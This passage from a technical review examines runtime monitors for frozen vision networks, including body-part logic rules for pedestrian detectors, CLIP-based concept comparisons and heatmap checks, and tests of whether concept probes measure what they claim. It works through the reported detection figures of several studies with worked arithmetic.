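| F1 for images, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.523 |

The image AUROC is 0.70 at best, which is modest for a safety monitor. The pixel AUROC values are higher, probably because many pixels are plain background that is easy to rank below the errors. The rule also can't mark the whole of a missed person, because it has no detectors for the torso or the empty corners of a person's box.

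Fuzzy logic and calibration together raised the image AUROC by 0.013 for Mask R-CNN and 0.025 for EfficientDet. They helped most at the untuned threshold of 0.5, where they raised F1 by about 0.10 for both networks. When each setting used its best threshold, the F1 values for EfficientDet were all between 0.749 and 0.755. Anyone with a few hundred labelled images for choosing a threshold could probably use the simple rounded rule with little loss in performance.

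For EfficientDet, Schwalbe and colleagues report a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. Whether this is a good result depends on what share of the images were faulty to begin with. The paper gives a single figure for this share, 27.7%, which can't apply to EfficientDet because that recall and precision would then require an image AUROC of at least 0.73, and the reported values are all below 0.70.

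The true share of faulty images can be estimated from another score in the paper, F10, which weights recall so heavily that flagging every image nearly maximizes it. EfficientDet's F10 of 0.993 is what flagging everything would give if about 58% of its images were faulty. (The same calculation for Mask R-CNN gives 28%, which matches the stated figure.) Flagging every EfficientDet image would then give a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.58. At the reported setting, the body-part monitor flags about 95% of all images, so it does barely better than flagging everything.

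The other reported setting, with a precision of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.10, is more useful. Out of 1,000 images, 580 of them faulty, the monitor would find about 58 faulty ones and raise about three false alarms. A team could use it to find failures to study, but a car could not rely on it to detect missed pedestrians.

### Why the weaker network gained more

EfficientDet misses more people than Mask R-CNN does, and the rule is somewhat better at separating EfficientDet's faulty images from its sound ones. One explanation is that more of EfficientDet's mistakes occur in its detection head, when the earlier layers encode an arm or a leg but the head fails to produce a confident person box. Mask R-CNN handles many of those cases correctly, so the people it misses may be ones whose limbs its layers don't encode, and the part detectors therefore don't detect them either.

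The images with the strongest rule violations partly support this. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered by an object or cropped by the edge of the picture, even though other body parts were visible. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when an obstacle split the view of a person into separate pieces, and its features for people seemed to overlap with those for animals and puppets.

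Another, less interesting explanation is that EfficientDet may produce more person boxes that score slightly below the threshold. A box with a score of 0.4 counts as a miss in these tests, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 would recover it without any part detectors. Schwalbe and colleagues don't compare the monitor with the network's own low-scoring boxes, so the results don't show how much the body parts add.

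### The rule in reverse

The researchers also tested a necessary condition, that a person should have a body part. If a predicted person box contains no sign of an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle, it may be a false detection. They counted a predicted box as false if its score was above 0.5 and labelled person boxes covered less than 20% of it.

With calibrated product logic, the AUROC for detecting false boxes was 0.930 for Mask R-CNN and 0.985 for EfficientDet, much higher than for missed people. But only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false. Out of 10,000 EfficientDet boxes, about three would be false, and a monitor that wrongly flagged only 1% of the good boxes would raise about 100 false alarms to find those three. Even with the best threshold, F1 was only 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.08 for EfficientDet.

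### Weak parts, exceptions and errors that break no rule

Part detectors can respond to the surroundings as well as to the part. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, fitted the same kind of 1×1 convolution to seven networks and pasted the test objects onto new backgrounds. The overlap for street signs was lower on road backgrounds than on arbitrary ones by 9.7% of its usual value, compared with only 2.3% for people. They did not test arms or legs, so it is unclear how much this affects the body-part monitor. Fitting the detectors on images with randomized backgrounds reduced the problem with little downside.

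The rule itself also has exceptions. Statues and puppets have limbs but are not people, and a leg detector may respond to a horse. The tests may understate such false alarms because they used 2,693 COCO validation images, exactly the number that contain a person. The false-alarm rate on images without people therefore seems to be unknown. The reverse rule has exceptions too, such as a person seen from behind in a long coat. Schwalbe and colleagues warn that assumptions about anatomy could make a safety guarantee unfair, since a rule may fit some people's bodies worse than others.

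Many errors break no rule. If a network labels a wolf "husky", the wolf's ears, fur and legs all fit the label. *Towards Faithful and Efficient Semantic Communication* (2026), which checks descriptions of scenes against logical constraints, notes that no check within a single view can identify a misclassified object with plausible attributes. It compares overlapping views of the same scene instead.

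The body-part rule also can't reveal a missed person if the part detectors miss that person's body parts too. With a body-part score of 0.1 and a person score of 0.05, the rule's truth value is 0.905, which is too high to signal an error. The average truth value over all pixels was also high, at 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet, because most pixels show no body part and therefore satisfy the rule.

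### Searching for violations

The 2025 position paper by Dankworth and Schwalbe proposes searching for small changes to an input that make a network break such a rule, but reports no experiments. Fuzzy logic suits this search because its formulas have usable gradients, which let a program adjust the pixels step by step to lower the rule's truth value.

A longer version from 2026, by Dankworth, Schwalbe and two co-authors, does test the idea. They pasted a small coloured rectangle into photographs of traffic signs, a different one for each class, so that networks would learn the rectangles instead of the signs. They then retrained the networks on a mix of clean and altered images. A vision transformer's F1 score on the original images was 0.132 before retraining, 0.926 after retraining with ordinary attacks on the label, and 0.939 after retraining with attacks on the rules.

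Most of the improvement therefore came with either kind of retraining. Across five networks, attacking the rules raised the F1 score by at most 0.02, and for the network that gained the most, single runs varied by more than that. A frozen network also cannot be retrained.

The 2026 paper also warns that rule compliance can be misleading when used to compare networks. A network that relies on the rectangles can satisfy the rules almost perfectly because the detectors never find the concepts in the "if" part. Before trusting a high compliance score, an engineer should count how often the "if" part was true.

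### Learning from failures without rules

Some recent monitors for object detectors work without named parts or rules. *LFA* (2026) labels a video frame as an error if the network missed any object in it, and trains a monitor to predict this label from the network's activations. Training the monitor requires examples of the network's failures, but does not require a rule that those failures would break.

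Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare the activations of YOLOv8, an object detector, with those of a second network, the general-purpose image model DINO. Both networks stay frozen while a small model learns to map their activations to similar vectors when YOLOv8 has found every person and to different vectors when it has missed someone.

On COCO's 2,693 validation images with people, this monitor had an AUROC of 92.9%. Three methods that detect unusual activations and aren't trained on failures scored between 52% and 54%. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images, and 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted when its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The gain was smaller on a separate collection of bad-weather images, from 66.1% to 71.4%.

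The 92.9% is far above the 63% to 70% for the body-part rule, but the two studies used different object detectors and different definitions of a faulty image. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor was also trained on tens of thousands of images labelled by whether YOLOv8 had missed someone, and it has to run DINO on every new image. It gives one score for the whole image, whereas the body-part rule marks the pixels where a limb was detected without a person.

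## Concepts named in words through a vision-language model

The body-part detectors in the previous section needed a mask for every training image. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures and their captions, can remove most of the work of making those masks. An engineer types a phrase such as "has wheels", and a program turns it into a detector for a frozen classifier.

### A shared space for pictures and text

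CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, has two encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained both encoders on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption. Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree:

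cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

CLIP can classify pictures without labelled examples. A program encodes the captions "an image of a truck" and "an image of a husky", then picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector. This is called zero-shot classification, and it works for concepts as well as classes.

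### Carrying a frozen representation into CLIP's space

A classifier trained without CLIP has its own representation z, which a program can't compare directly with CLIP's text vectors. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that an affine map, Mz + d, is often enough to translate z into CLIP's representation. M is a table of weights and d is a vector of constants. To fit them, a program runs the same photographs through the frozen classifier's encoder and CLIP's image encoder, then minimizes the average squared distance between Mz + d and CLIP's image vector. Fitting the map doesn't require labels for the photographs.

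For a ResNet18 and a version of CLIP that both represent each picture with 512 numbers, the map has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 fitted parameters. A single logistic detector has only 513, but the same map can be used for any number of phrases.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the map affine because a more flexible one might change the meaning of the representation. They also tried the opposite direction, mapping the text vectors into the classifier's space, but this worked less well. This may be because CLIP's vectors have fewer dimensions than those of most of the classifiers they studied, so the map had to predict more numbers than it was given.

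Using the mapped representations, transformers trained on ImageNet without labels could sort pictures into 17 broad groups with 85% accuracy. Most of the networks recognized colours better than CLIP did, but on written digits they were only slightly better than guessing. A phrase such as "shows the number 7" would therefore make a poor detector, even if CLIP's text encoder handled it well.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes like those of CIFAR-10. People labelled each photograph with attributes such as wheels, ears and wings. Similarity to the attribute's text vector predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.8, without fitting to any of them.

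### From a phrase to a comparison

Different captions for the same concept give slightly different vectors. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) therefore put each concept name into about 70 caption templates, encode every caption and use the average of the resulting vectors as the concept's vector.

Suppose Mz + d is (2, 1, 2) for one photograph, and the vectors for wheels and ears are (3, 0, 4) and (0, 4, 3). The photograph's vector has length 3 and the other two have length 5. The cosine similarity is 14/15 ≈ 0.93 for wheels and 10/15 ≈ 0.67 for ears, so the comparison "wheels > ears" is true.

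The length of Mz + d appears in both cosines and cancels out of the comparison. If u is the wheels vector scaled to length one and v is the ears vector scaled the same way, "wheels > ears" is true exactly when

(u − v) · (Mz + d) > 0

This is a linear function of z, so the comparison divides the representation space into two half-spaces, as the logistic detector does. The weights come from two phrases and the map instead of labelled photographs of wheels. Like any detector on z, the comparison can't distinguish pictures that have the same representation.

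Deciding from a similarity whether a picture contains wheels requires a threshold, which CLIP does not provide. To search for pictures, Moayeri and colleagues required a similarity at least three standard deviations above the concept's mean, a threshold that can be calculated from unlabelled pictures. They also warn that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so someone who wants pictures without snow should encode "snow" and require a low similarity.

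### Rules in words and attempts to prove them

Mangal and colleagues built a small specification language, Conspec, around these comparisons. Its basic statements are that one concept is stronger than another in an input, and that the classifier predicts a given class. "Not", "and" and "or" combine these statements into rules such as "if the prediction is truck, then wheels > ears". Conspec can also state that an input has a concept, which means that the concept scores higher than every other concept on a chosen list, usually of irrelevant ones.

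They derived rules for RIVAL10 from 18 of its attributes. An attribute was relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Every relevant attribute should score higher than every irrelevant one. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons. The ten classes have 522 comparisons in total. In normal use, an expert would write the rules and no images would need attribute labels.

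Some classes are hard to tell apart with these rules. The three attributes relevant for cars (wheels, metallic and rectangular) are also relevant for trucks. A truck that satisfies all the comparisons for trucks must also satisfy 36 of the 45 for cars, so a truck mislabelled "car" may break few rules or none.

Mangal and colleagues then tried to prove such rules for whole regions of inputs to a ResNet18, not just for individual pictures. The class and the concept scores depend on the picture only through the representation z, so the proof has to cover only the head and the map, not the encoder. The ResNet18's head is a single linear layer, so every condition in the proof is linear. A standard solver searches the region for a representation that the head labels "truck" but that violates "wheels > ears". If there is none, the rule holds throughout the region. Each search took at most a few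 seconds.

The regions were boxes that set a minimum and maximum for each of the 512 activations. One kind of box covered all images that the network assigned to a class, and a smaller kind covered only the correctly classified ones. Mangal and colleagues also divided each class into groups with similar patterns of active neurons, which gave 11 small boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

Violations were less severe in the smaller boxes, but only three of the 21 small boxes satisfied every rule tested. Each of those three contained a single valid input, so the proof amounted to checking one picture. Mangal and colleagues also tested only the easier rules, keeping comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images. When they tested CLIP itself as the classifier, the solver found a counterexample in every case.

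The shape of the regions is a likely reason. Suppose two activations are always either both 0 or both 1 in real photographs. The smallest box around those activations also contains the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which no photograph produces. A box in 512 dimensions has 2^512 corners, and the solver can use any of them. A counterexample may therefore reveal a real fault in the network, or it may be a representation that no photograph would produce. Nobody has an exact mathematical description of the representations that real photographs produce, so the solver can't exclude the others.

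A proof would also have depended on CLIP. In these rules, "wheels" means whatever direction CLIP's text encoder assigns to the word, so a rule can hold for that direction even if it corresponds to something other than wheels. Mangal and colleagues suggest checking the rules on each input at run time instead of proving them, which avoids having to describe a region.

### Where the network's errors came from

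Several of the same researchers took up that suggestion a year later in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues. They studied a ResNet18 that classified 96.73% of RIVAL10's 5,000 test images correctly. Their map from the network's 512-number representation to CLIP's reproduced 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on the test images (R² = 0.786). The remaining 21.4% may include details that matter for some concepts.

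They first used the map to sort the network's 163 errors into encoder errors and head errors. They could sort only the 145 images that CLIP's zero-shot classifier labelled correctly when given the pictures directly. For each of these, they ran the same classifier on the mapped representation from the ResNet18. If the label was now wrong, they counted the image as an encoder error, and if it was still right, as a head error.

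By this test, 61 of the 145 errors (42%) were encoder errors and 84 (58%) were head errors. For example, one photograph of a ship was classified as "frog" through the map, which indicates an encoder error. Another was classified as "ship" through the map although the network had labelled it "dog", which indicates a head error.

Hu and colleagues tested the method by damaging the network in known places. After they randomized a few neurons in every convolutional layer of the encoder, the method counted 4,271 encoder errors and 405 head errors. After they randomized weights in the head instead, it counted 101 encoder errors and 4,571 head errors.

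The encoder was undamaged in the test that produced the count of 101 images. At most 61 of those images can be among the original encoder errors, so the undamaged network labeled at least 40 of the 101 correctly even though the mapped representation gave the wrong label. The map or CLIP must have caused those 40 or more errors, and may also have caused some of the original 61.

The method did worse at locating damage in a particular block of layers. When Hu and colleagues damaged the third of the encoder's four main blocks, only 28% of the resulting errors counted as encoder errors. When they split the network earlier, so that this block belonged to the head, the share fell to 10%. It should have fallen, but from a starting point far above 50%.

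The result was clearer when Hu and colleagues attacked the test images deliberately. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to push the network towards a wrong label. The attack could change no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network then misclassified every image, and 93.27% of these errors were encoder errors. On the truck pictures, the attack often changed the results of comparisons such as "wheels > tail", but hardly changed those of "rectangular > horns". A rule about wheels and tails would therefore have been a poor defence, because the attack changed the comparison it relied on as well as the label.

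### Comparing heatmaps at run time

For the run-time check, Hu and colleagues arrange all the comparisons among the 18 concepts in an 18 by 18 grid, which they call a heatmap. For a single picture, each of the 324 cells is 1 if the row's concept scores higher than the column's and 0 otherwise. Only 153 of these comparisons are separate, because "wheels > ears" is the reverse of "ears > wheels" and no concept can score higher than itself. Together they contain only the order of the 18 similarity scores.

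For each class, the program prepares two summary heatmaps in advance, one from pictures that the network correctly assigned to the class and one from pictures that it wrongly assigned to the class. A cell in a summary is 1 if at least 60% of the pictures satisfy the comparison. Hu and colleagues chose 60% because it gave the highest detection accuracy.

The method compares a new picture's heatmap with both summaries for its predicted class. Its similarity to each summary is the number of cells that are 1 in both the heatmap and the summary, divided by the number that are 1 in either. Suppose the heatmap of a picture labelled "truck" has 153 ones, the correct summary has 140 and they share 125. The similarity is 125/168, or 0.74. If the faulty summary has 120 ones and shares 95 with the heatmap, the similarity is 95/178, or 0.53, and the prediction passes.

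This check learns from past errors which comparisons look suspicious, instead of using the expert's list of what a truck should have. That matters for attacked pictures, because an attack that produces the label "truck" also tends to satisfy the comparisons relevant to trucks. Hu and colleagues found that attacked pictures differed in the other comparisons, such as those between two animal features, which came out more randomly.

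They built the summaries from three quarters of the test images and tested the check on the rest. The table gives the totals for each attack. FGSM changes the image in one step, FAB searches for a very small change that alters the label, and the mixture combines the four attacks.

| Attack | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images passed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each colour value | 67.8% | 79.2% |
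| FAB | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| PGD, limit on the overall change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Mixture | 63.1% | 84.7% |

The attack with the 9.7% rate was so weak that the network still labelled 96.3% of the altered images correctly. There was usually no error to find, so the low rate is less of a failure than it seems. The other rates are useful but probably optimistic, because each test used the same kind of attack as the summaries and no attacker tried to evade the check.

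For ordinary misclassifications, the published figures contradict each other. The introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80% for both attacks and misclassifications. In the results table, the share of errors detected ranges from 50% to 100% across the ten classes, but the total row gives 16.3%. The rate over all errors can't be lower than the lowest class rate, and in the attack results the totals are close to the class averages. The total row also gives 95.1% for the share of correct predictions that pass, although the average across the classes is 72%. The total row may come from a different calculation, such as one pair of summaries for all classes, but the paper does not explain it.

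The test was also very small. A quarter of 163 errors is about 41, or four per class on average, so a 50% detection rate for a class could mean that one of two errors was detected. The table below applies both sets of rates to a test set of 1,250 images with 41 errors.

| | Using the total row | Using the class averages |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 7 of 41 | 30 of 41 |
| Right predictions flagged | 59 | 336 |
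| Coverage | 95% | 71% |
| Accuracy of passed predictions | 97.1% | 98.8% |

With either set of rates, about nine out of ten flags would be false alarms. Hu and colleagues don't compare the check with the network's softmax confidence, so there is no evidence that the heatmaps find errors that confidence would miss.

Their other results suggest two simpler checks that might do better. One is to run CLIP on every picture and flag any prediction that differs from CLIP's label. This would catch at least 145 of the 163 errors and flag only about 42 of the more than 4,800 correct predictions. Hu and colleagues mention this option but consider CLIP too computationally demanding to run on each input. The check would also be less useful for specialist images, on which CLIP is often less accurate than the classifier it checks.

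The other check takes little computation because it uses only the map and the text vectors. A program could give the mapped representation to the zero-shot classifier and flag the prediction if the labels differ. By definition, this catches all 84 head errors, or 52% of the total. In the test with the damaged head, the mapped label differed from CLIP's own on about 2% of the images, so the false-alarm rate might be similar. But the check compares two class labels, so it gives a reviewer no concepts to look at.

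*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using the heatmaps at run time in aerospace and other safety-critical systems. It also describes rules about the order of events, such as one requiring a rover on a marked path to eventually reach a traffic cone. A program decides whether each video frame shows the path or the cone by testing whether CLIP's similarity score exceeds 0.4. The paper is a research proposal with a worked example and reports no new detection rates.

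### Confidence from ranked concepts

A heatmap only records the order of the concept scores, so a program can also use that order directly. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) turns it into a confidence score. The classifier in that paper is CLIP itself, so the method needs no map between the classifier and CLIP, and the results don't show how well it would work on a separate frozen network.

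Each class gets a list of K concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. For small sets of classes, the researchers asked the language model GPT-3.5 for suggestions and picked the ten most distinctive by hand. The program scores a picture against every concept of every class and keeps the K highest-scoring concepts. The confidence is 1 if all K belong to one class and lower if they come from several. The simple version, ORCA-B, predicts the class with the most concepts among the top K and uses that class's share of the K as the confidence.

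ORCA-R gives more weight to higher-ranked concepts. The first concept gets a weight of log(K + 1), the next log K, and so on down to log 2, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. For K = 3 they are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.22. If the top three concepts belong to truck, truck and car, in that order, the confidence in "truck" is 0.78. If the order is car, truck, truck, it is 0.56. ORCA-B would give 0.67 in both cases.

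Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with nine baselines, which combined three ways of classifying with CLIP with three confidence measures. The table shows results for ViT-B/32, one of the two CLIP versions they tested. Both baselines in the table use softmax confidence, one computed from class names and the other from each class's average concept score. "Errors accepted" is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct ones. EuroSAT and RESISC45 are collections of satellite and aerial images.

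| Images | AUROC, class names | AUROC, averaged concepts | AUROC, ORCA-R | Errors accepted, class names | Errors accepted, averaged concepts | Errors accepted, ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 58.7% | 58.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 79.4% | 80.8% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| EuroSAT | 76.4% | 73.9% | 77.6% | 80.2% | 77.5% | 71.3% |
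| RESISC45 | 77.9% | 77.5% | 78.2% | 80.4% | 82.3% | 76.5% |

The gains in AUROC are small, and on ImageNet averaging the concept scores does about as well as ranking them. ORCA-R helps more with confident errors, particularly on EuroSAT, but more than half of the errors still go undetected on every dataset. The published results don't support the paper's claim that ORCA-R beats every baseline on every measure for satellite images. On RESISC45, for example, averaging several captions per class gave a slightly higher AUROC of 78.4%. The methods also predict different classes for some pictures, so each method has a different set of errors to detect.

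One of the ORCA examples is a photograph of a ship that also shows a road. Using class names, CLIP labelled it "automobile" with high confidence. The concept scores were high for "four wheels" and "road vehicle", which belong to automobile, but also for "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to truck, so ORCA's confidence was low. The ranking gave a useful warning, but only because the false concepts were divided between two classes. A rule requiring automobiles to have wheels would have accepted the prediction.

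### Concepts that CLIP infers from the class

The ship's "four wheels" may be part of a wider problem. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible or on the image showing a class that usually has it. The test uses pictures of a class with the concept in view, pictures of the same class with the concept out of view, and pictures of another class that never has it. For the concept "tail", these could be a fox with its tail visible, a fox with its tail out of view, and an object without a tail.

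The table gives the average scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which pictures without the concept scored higher on average than pictures of the same class with it. MonumAI contains pictures of monuments labelled by architectural style, and CUB contains pictures of birds labelled by species.

| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
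|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On ImageNet, removing the concept lowered the score by 0.17, while changing the class as well lowered it by a further 4.36. Among images of the same class, the AUROC for telling whether the concept was visible was between 0.485 and 0.550, close to guessing.

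Part of this may be due to the choice of pictures. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that pictures without the concept were more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. The experiment still shows that a high score is weak evidence that the part is there, but it doesn't show that CLIP never responds to the visible part.

This also changes how to interpret Moayeri and colleagues' AUROC of 0.8 on RIVAL10, which they computed over all ten classes at once. Attributes and classes are so closely linked in that dataset that a linear classifier given the true attributes picks the right class 94.5% of the time, so a model could predict "wheels" fairly well just by recognizing cars and trucks. Mangal and colleagues tested their concept vectors by counting how often trucks satisfied the truck comparisons, and a model that inferred wheels from "truck" would pass that test too.

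A conformity check needs evidence about wheels that doesn't come from the class. Suppose the network labels a snowcat, which runs on tracks, as a truck. A detector that responds to wheels would give the picture a low score, and the check would flag the label. If the score mainly reflects how truck-like the picture is, the snowcat gets a high wheel score and passes. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only CLIP's own image vectors, but a map fitted to reproduce those vectors probably has the same weakness.

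The check can still catch some head errors, but it then acts as a second classifier on the same representation, much like the concepts built from class labels. The message "no wheels" may mean only "doesn't look like a truck", so a reviewer who takes it literally could misjudge what the network detected. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) similarly warns that when a monitor measures distances between vectors, closeness may not match the logical distinction a rule needs.

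Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a partial remedy called CHILI. CLIP's score is approximately a sum of contributions from its attention heads, the components that exchange information between image patches. CHILI gives more weight to the heads whose activity overlaps with the labelled location of the concept and discards most of the contribution from the surroundings. This raised the AUROC from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. All three are still weak detectors, and fitting the weights requires pictures with masks, although typed phrases were supposed to replace that kind of labelling.

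## Whether the detector measures its concept and the network uses it

An engineer tests a new wheel detector on 200 photographs, half of which show wheels, and it classifies 176 (88%) correctly. Roads appear in 90 of the 100 photographs with wheels and in 14 of the 100 without. A detector that responded only to roads would also get 90 + 86 = 176 right, so the engineer can't tell from the accuracy whether this one responds to wheels or only to roads.

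A wheel detector can be highly accurate even when readability, alignment or use fails, though engineers often treat high accuracy as proof of all three. Readability means that the representation contains information about wheels in a form that a detector can extract. Alignment means that the detector responds to the wheels themselves and not to something that tends to appear with them. Use means that the network's prediction depends on wheels. For example, the representation may contain information about wheels while the detector responds to the road and the network recognizes trucks by their outline.

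### Readability and control tasks

A flexible detector can score well by memorizing, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this memorization with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. They fitted detectors, called probes, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing which word has which tag.

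| Probe | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points better on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorizing. The control task also affects the choice of layer. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but the difference in accuracy between the real and random tasks was larger on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0).

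A rough equivalent for pictures is to label each class yes or no at random and fit a detector to those labels. The class pairs that Nanda and colleagues used, such as dog/airplane, are nearly as arbitrary, and the detectors learned them well. A "wheels" detector on a late layer could therefore learn only which classes have wheels, much as CLIP's concept scores often follow the picture's class.

### Alignment and what accuracy hides

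Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much of a detector's accuracy comes from things other than its concept. They fitted logistic detectors to a late block of a pretrained ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, horses and buildings. They fitted each detector on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, then tested it on 200 more. All the detectors classified their fitting pictures perfectly, but they averaged 81% on the test pictures.

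The researchers then fitted detectors without any pictures of the object. For horses, they ran the ordinary horse detector on pictures without horses until it had wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them. They then fitted a second detector to separate these 50 pictures from others without horses. Detectors made this way averaged 74% on real examples of their concepts. Their weights had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 with those of the ordinary detectors, compared with 0.44 between the detectors for sinks and toilets.

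The experiment doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that a detector can reach high accuracy while relying entirely on spurious correlations. The ordinary detector selected the examples for the second one, so whatever it had learned about horses could influence the second detector. Also, some of the false alarms may be cows, which share real features with horses.

Changing the backgrounds is a more direct test. The researchers replaced everything around the object with a random picture that didn't contain the concept, and called the detectors' accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". They also measured how much of a detector's positive evidence came from positions inside the object's outline. The table compares several ways of fitting the detectors. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

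| Detector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, full grid | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Logistic, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of averages, full grid | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Fitted to object masks, full grid | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Fitted to object masks, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The ordinary logistic detectors lost most of their advantage over guessing. Even the best method reached only 0.607, so the artificial pictures may also have made the object harder for the network to represent, which could account for some of the loss. The ranking still shows that the most accurate detectors on ordinary pictures were not the most accurate on new backgrounds.

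The last column is harder to interpret because a detector that spread its evidence evenly over the picture would score the fraction of the picture that the object covers. A score of 0.161 could therefore be good for small objects and poor for large ones. Maps of the evidence in individual pictures are more informative. The logistic car detector often responded to the lower parts of cars, including the wheels, and to stretches of road, while the mask-fitted one responded to shiny metal. The building detector often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because it was detecting sky.

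A further measure, augmentation robustness, compares the representation of a picture before and after a change that should not affect the concept, such as flipping it or replacing its background:

R = 1 − average of |w · Δz| / |Δz|

Here Δz is the change in the representation and w is the detector's weight vector, scaled to length one. A value of 1 means the detector's score did not change. The logistic detectors had a value of 0.938 for new backgrounds. With the usual picture size, this layer has 100,352 activations, so a randomly chosen direction would have a value of about 0.997. The detectors were therefore about 25 times as sensitive to the background as a random direction would be.

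The engineer with the wheel detector can run a simpler test by scoring the unusual photographs separately. A detector that responds only to roads misclassifies all 10 pictures of wheels without a road and all 14 pictures of a road without wheels. Both groups are small, so the engineer should collect more of each, for example trucks in warehouses for the first and empty roads for the second. Adding some of these pictures to the fitting set can also correct the detector. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic detectors kept improving with more data, but the difference of averages did not, because one counterexample among 100 pictures barely changes an average.

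### Stability across samples and starting points

If a detector measures a definite property of the representation, refitting it should give nearly the same weights. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* tests this in six networks by fitting each detector 15 times under different starting conditions. The stability score is the average F1 score times the average cosine similarity between the 15 weight vectors.

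In the last layer tested in a ResNet50, detectors on pooled activations had an F1 score of 0.96 and a cosine similarity of 0.87. Detectors on the full grid had a similar F1 score, about 0.97, but a cosine similarity of only 0.65, or an angle of about 50 degrees. The paper recommends pooling by default and using at least 40 to 60 pictures per concept, because 80 were usually only slightly better.

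The detector's weights also vary with the choice of negative examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that when the positive examples stay the same and the negatives are N random pictures, the variance of the weights falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Random pictures are easy to collect, and using 500 instead of 50 would cut the standard deviation of the weights by a factor of about three.

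A stable detector can still be misaligned with its concept. If nearly every wheel picture shows a road and few of the negatives do, adding more pictures of the same kind will make the detector settle more consistently on a mixture of wheels and road. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) finds in two-dimensional toy examples that the difference of averages still gives the right direction under noise and changes of random seed, while a fitted boundary does not. But in the background test of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, the difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy.

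Instability is more informative, because it shows that the fitting pictures did not determine what the detector should respond to. Two wheel detectors whose directions are 50 degrees apart may agree on almost every photograph from the original source but disagree on photographs from a new site.

### Erasing a concept to test use

A network can contain a concept that has no effect on its prediction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for this by erasing the concept from the representation and passing what remains to the head. Erasing one direction takes a single subtraction:

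z′ = z − (w · z / |w|²) w

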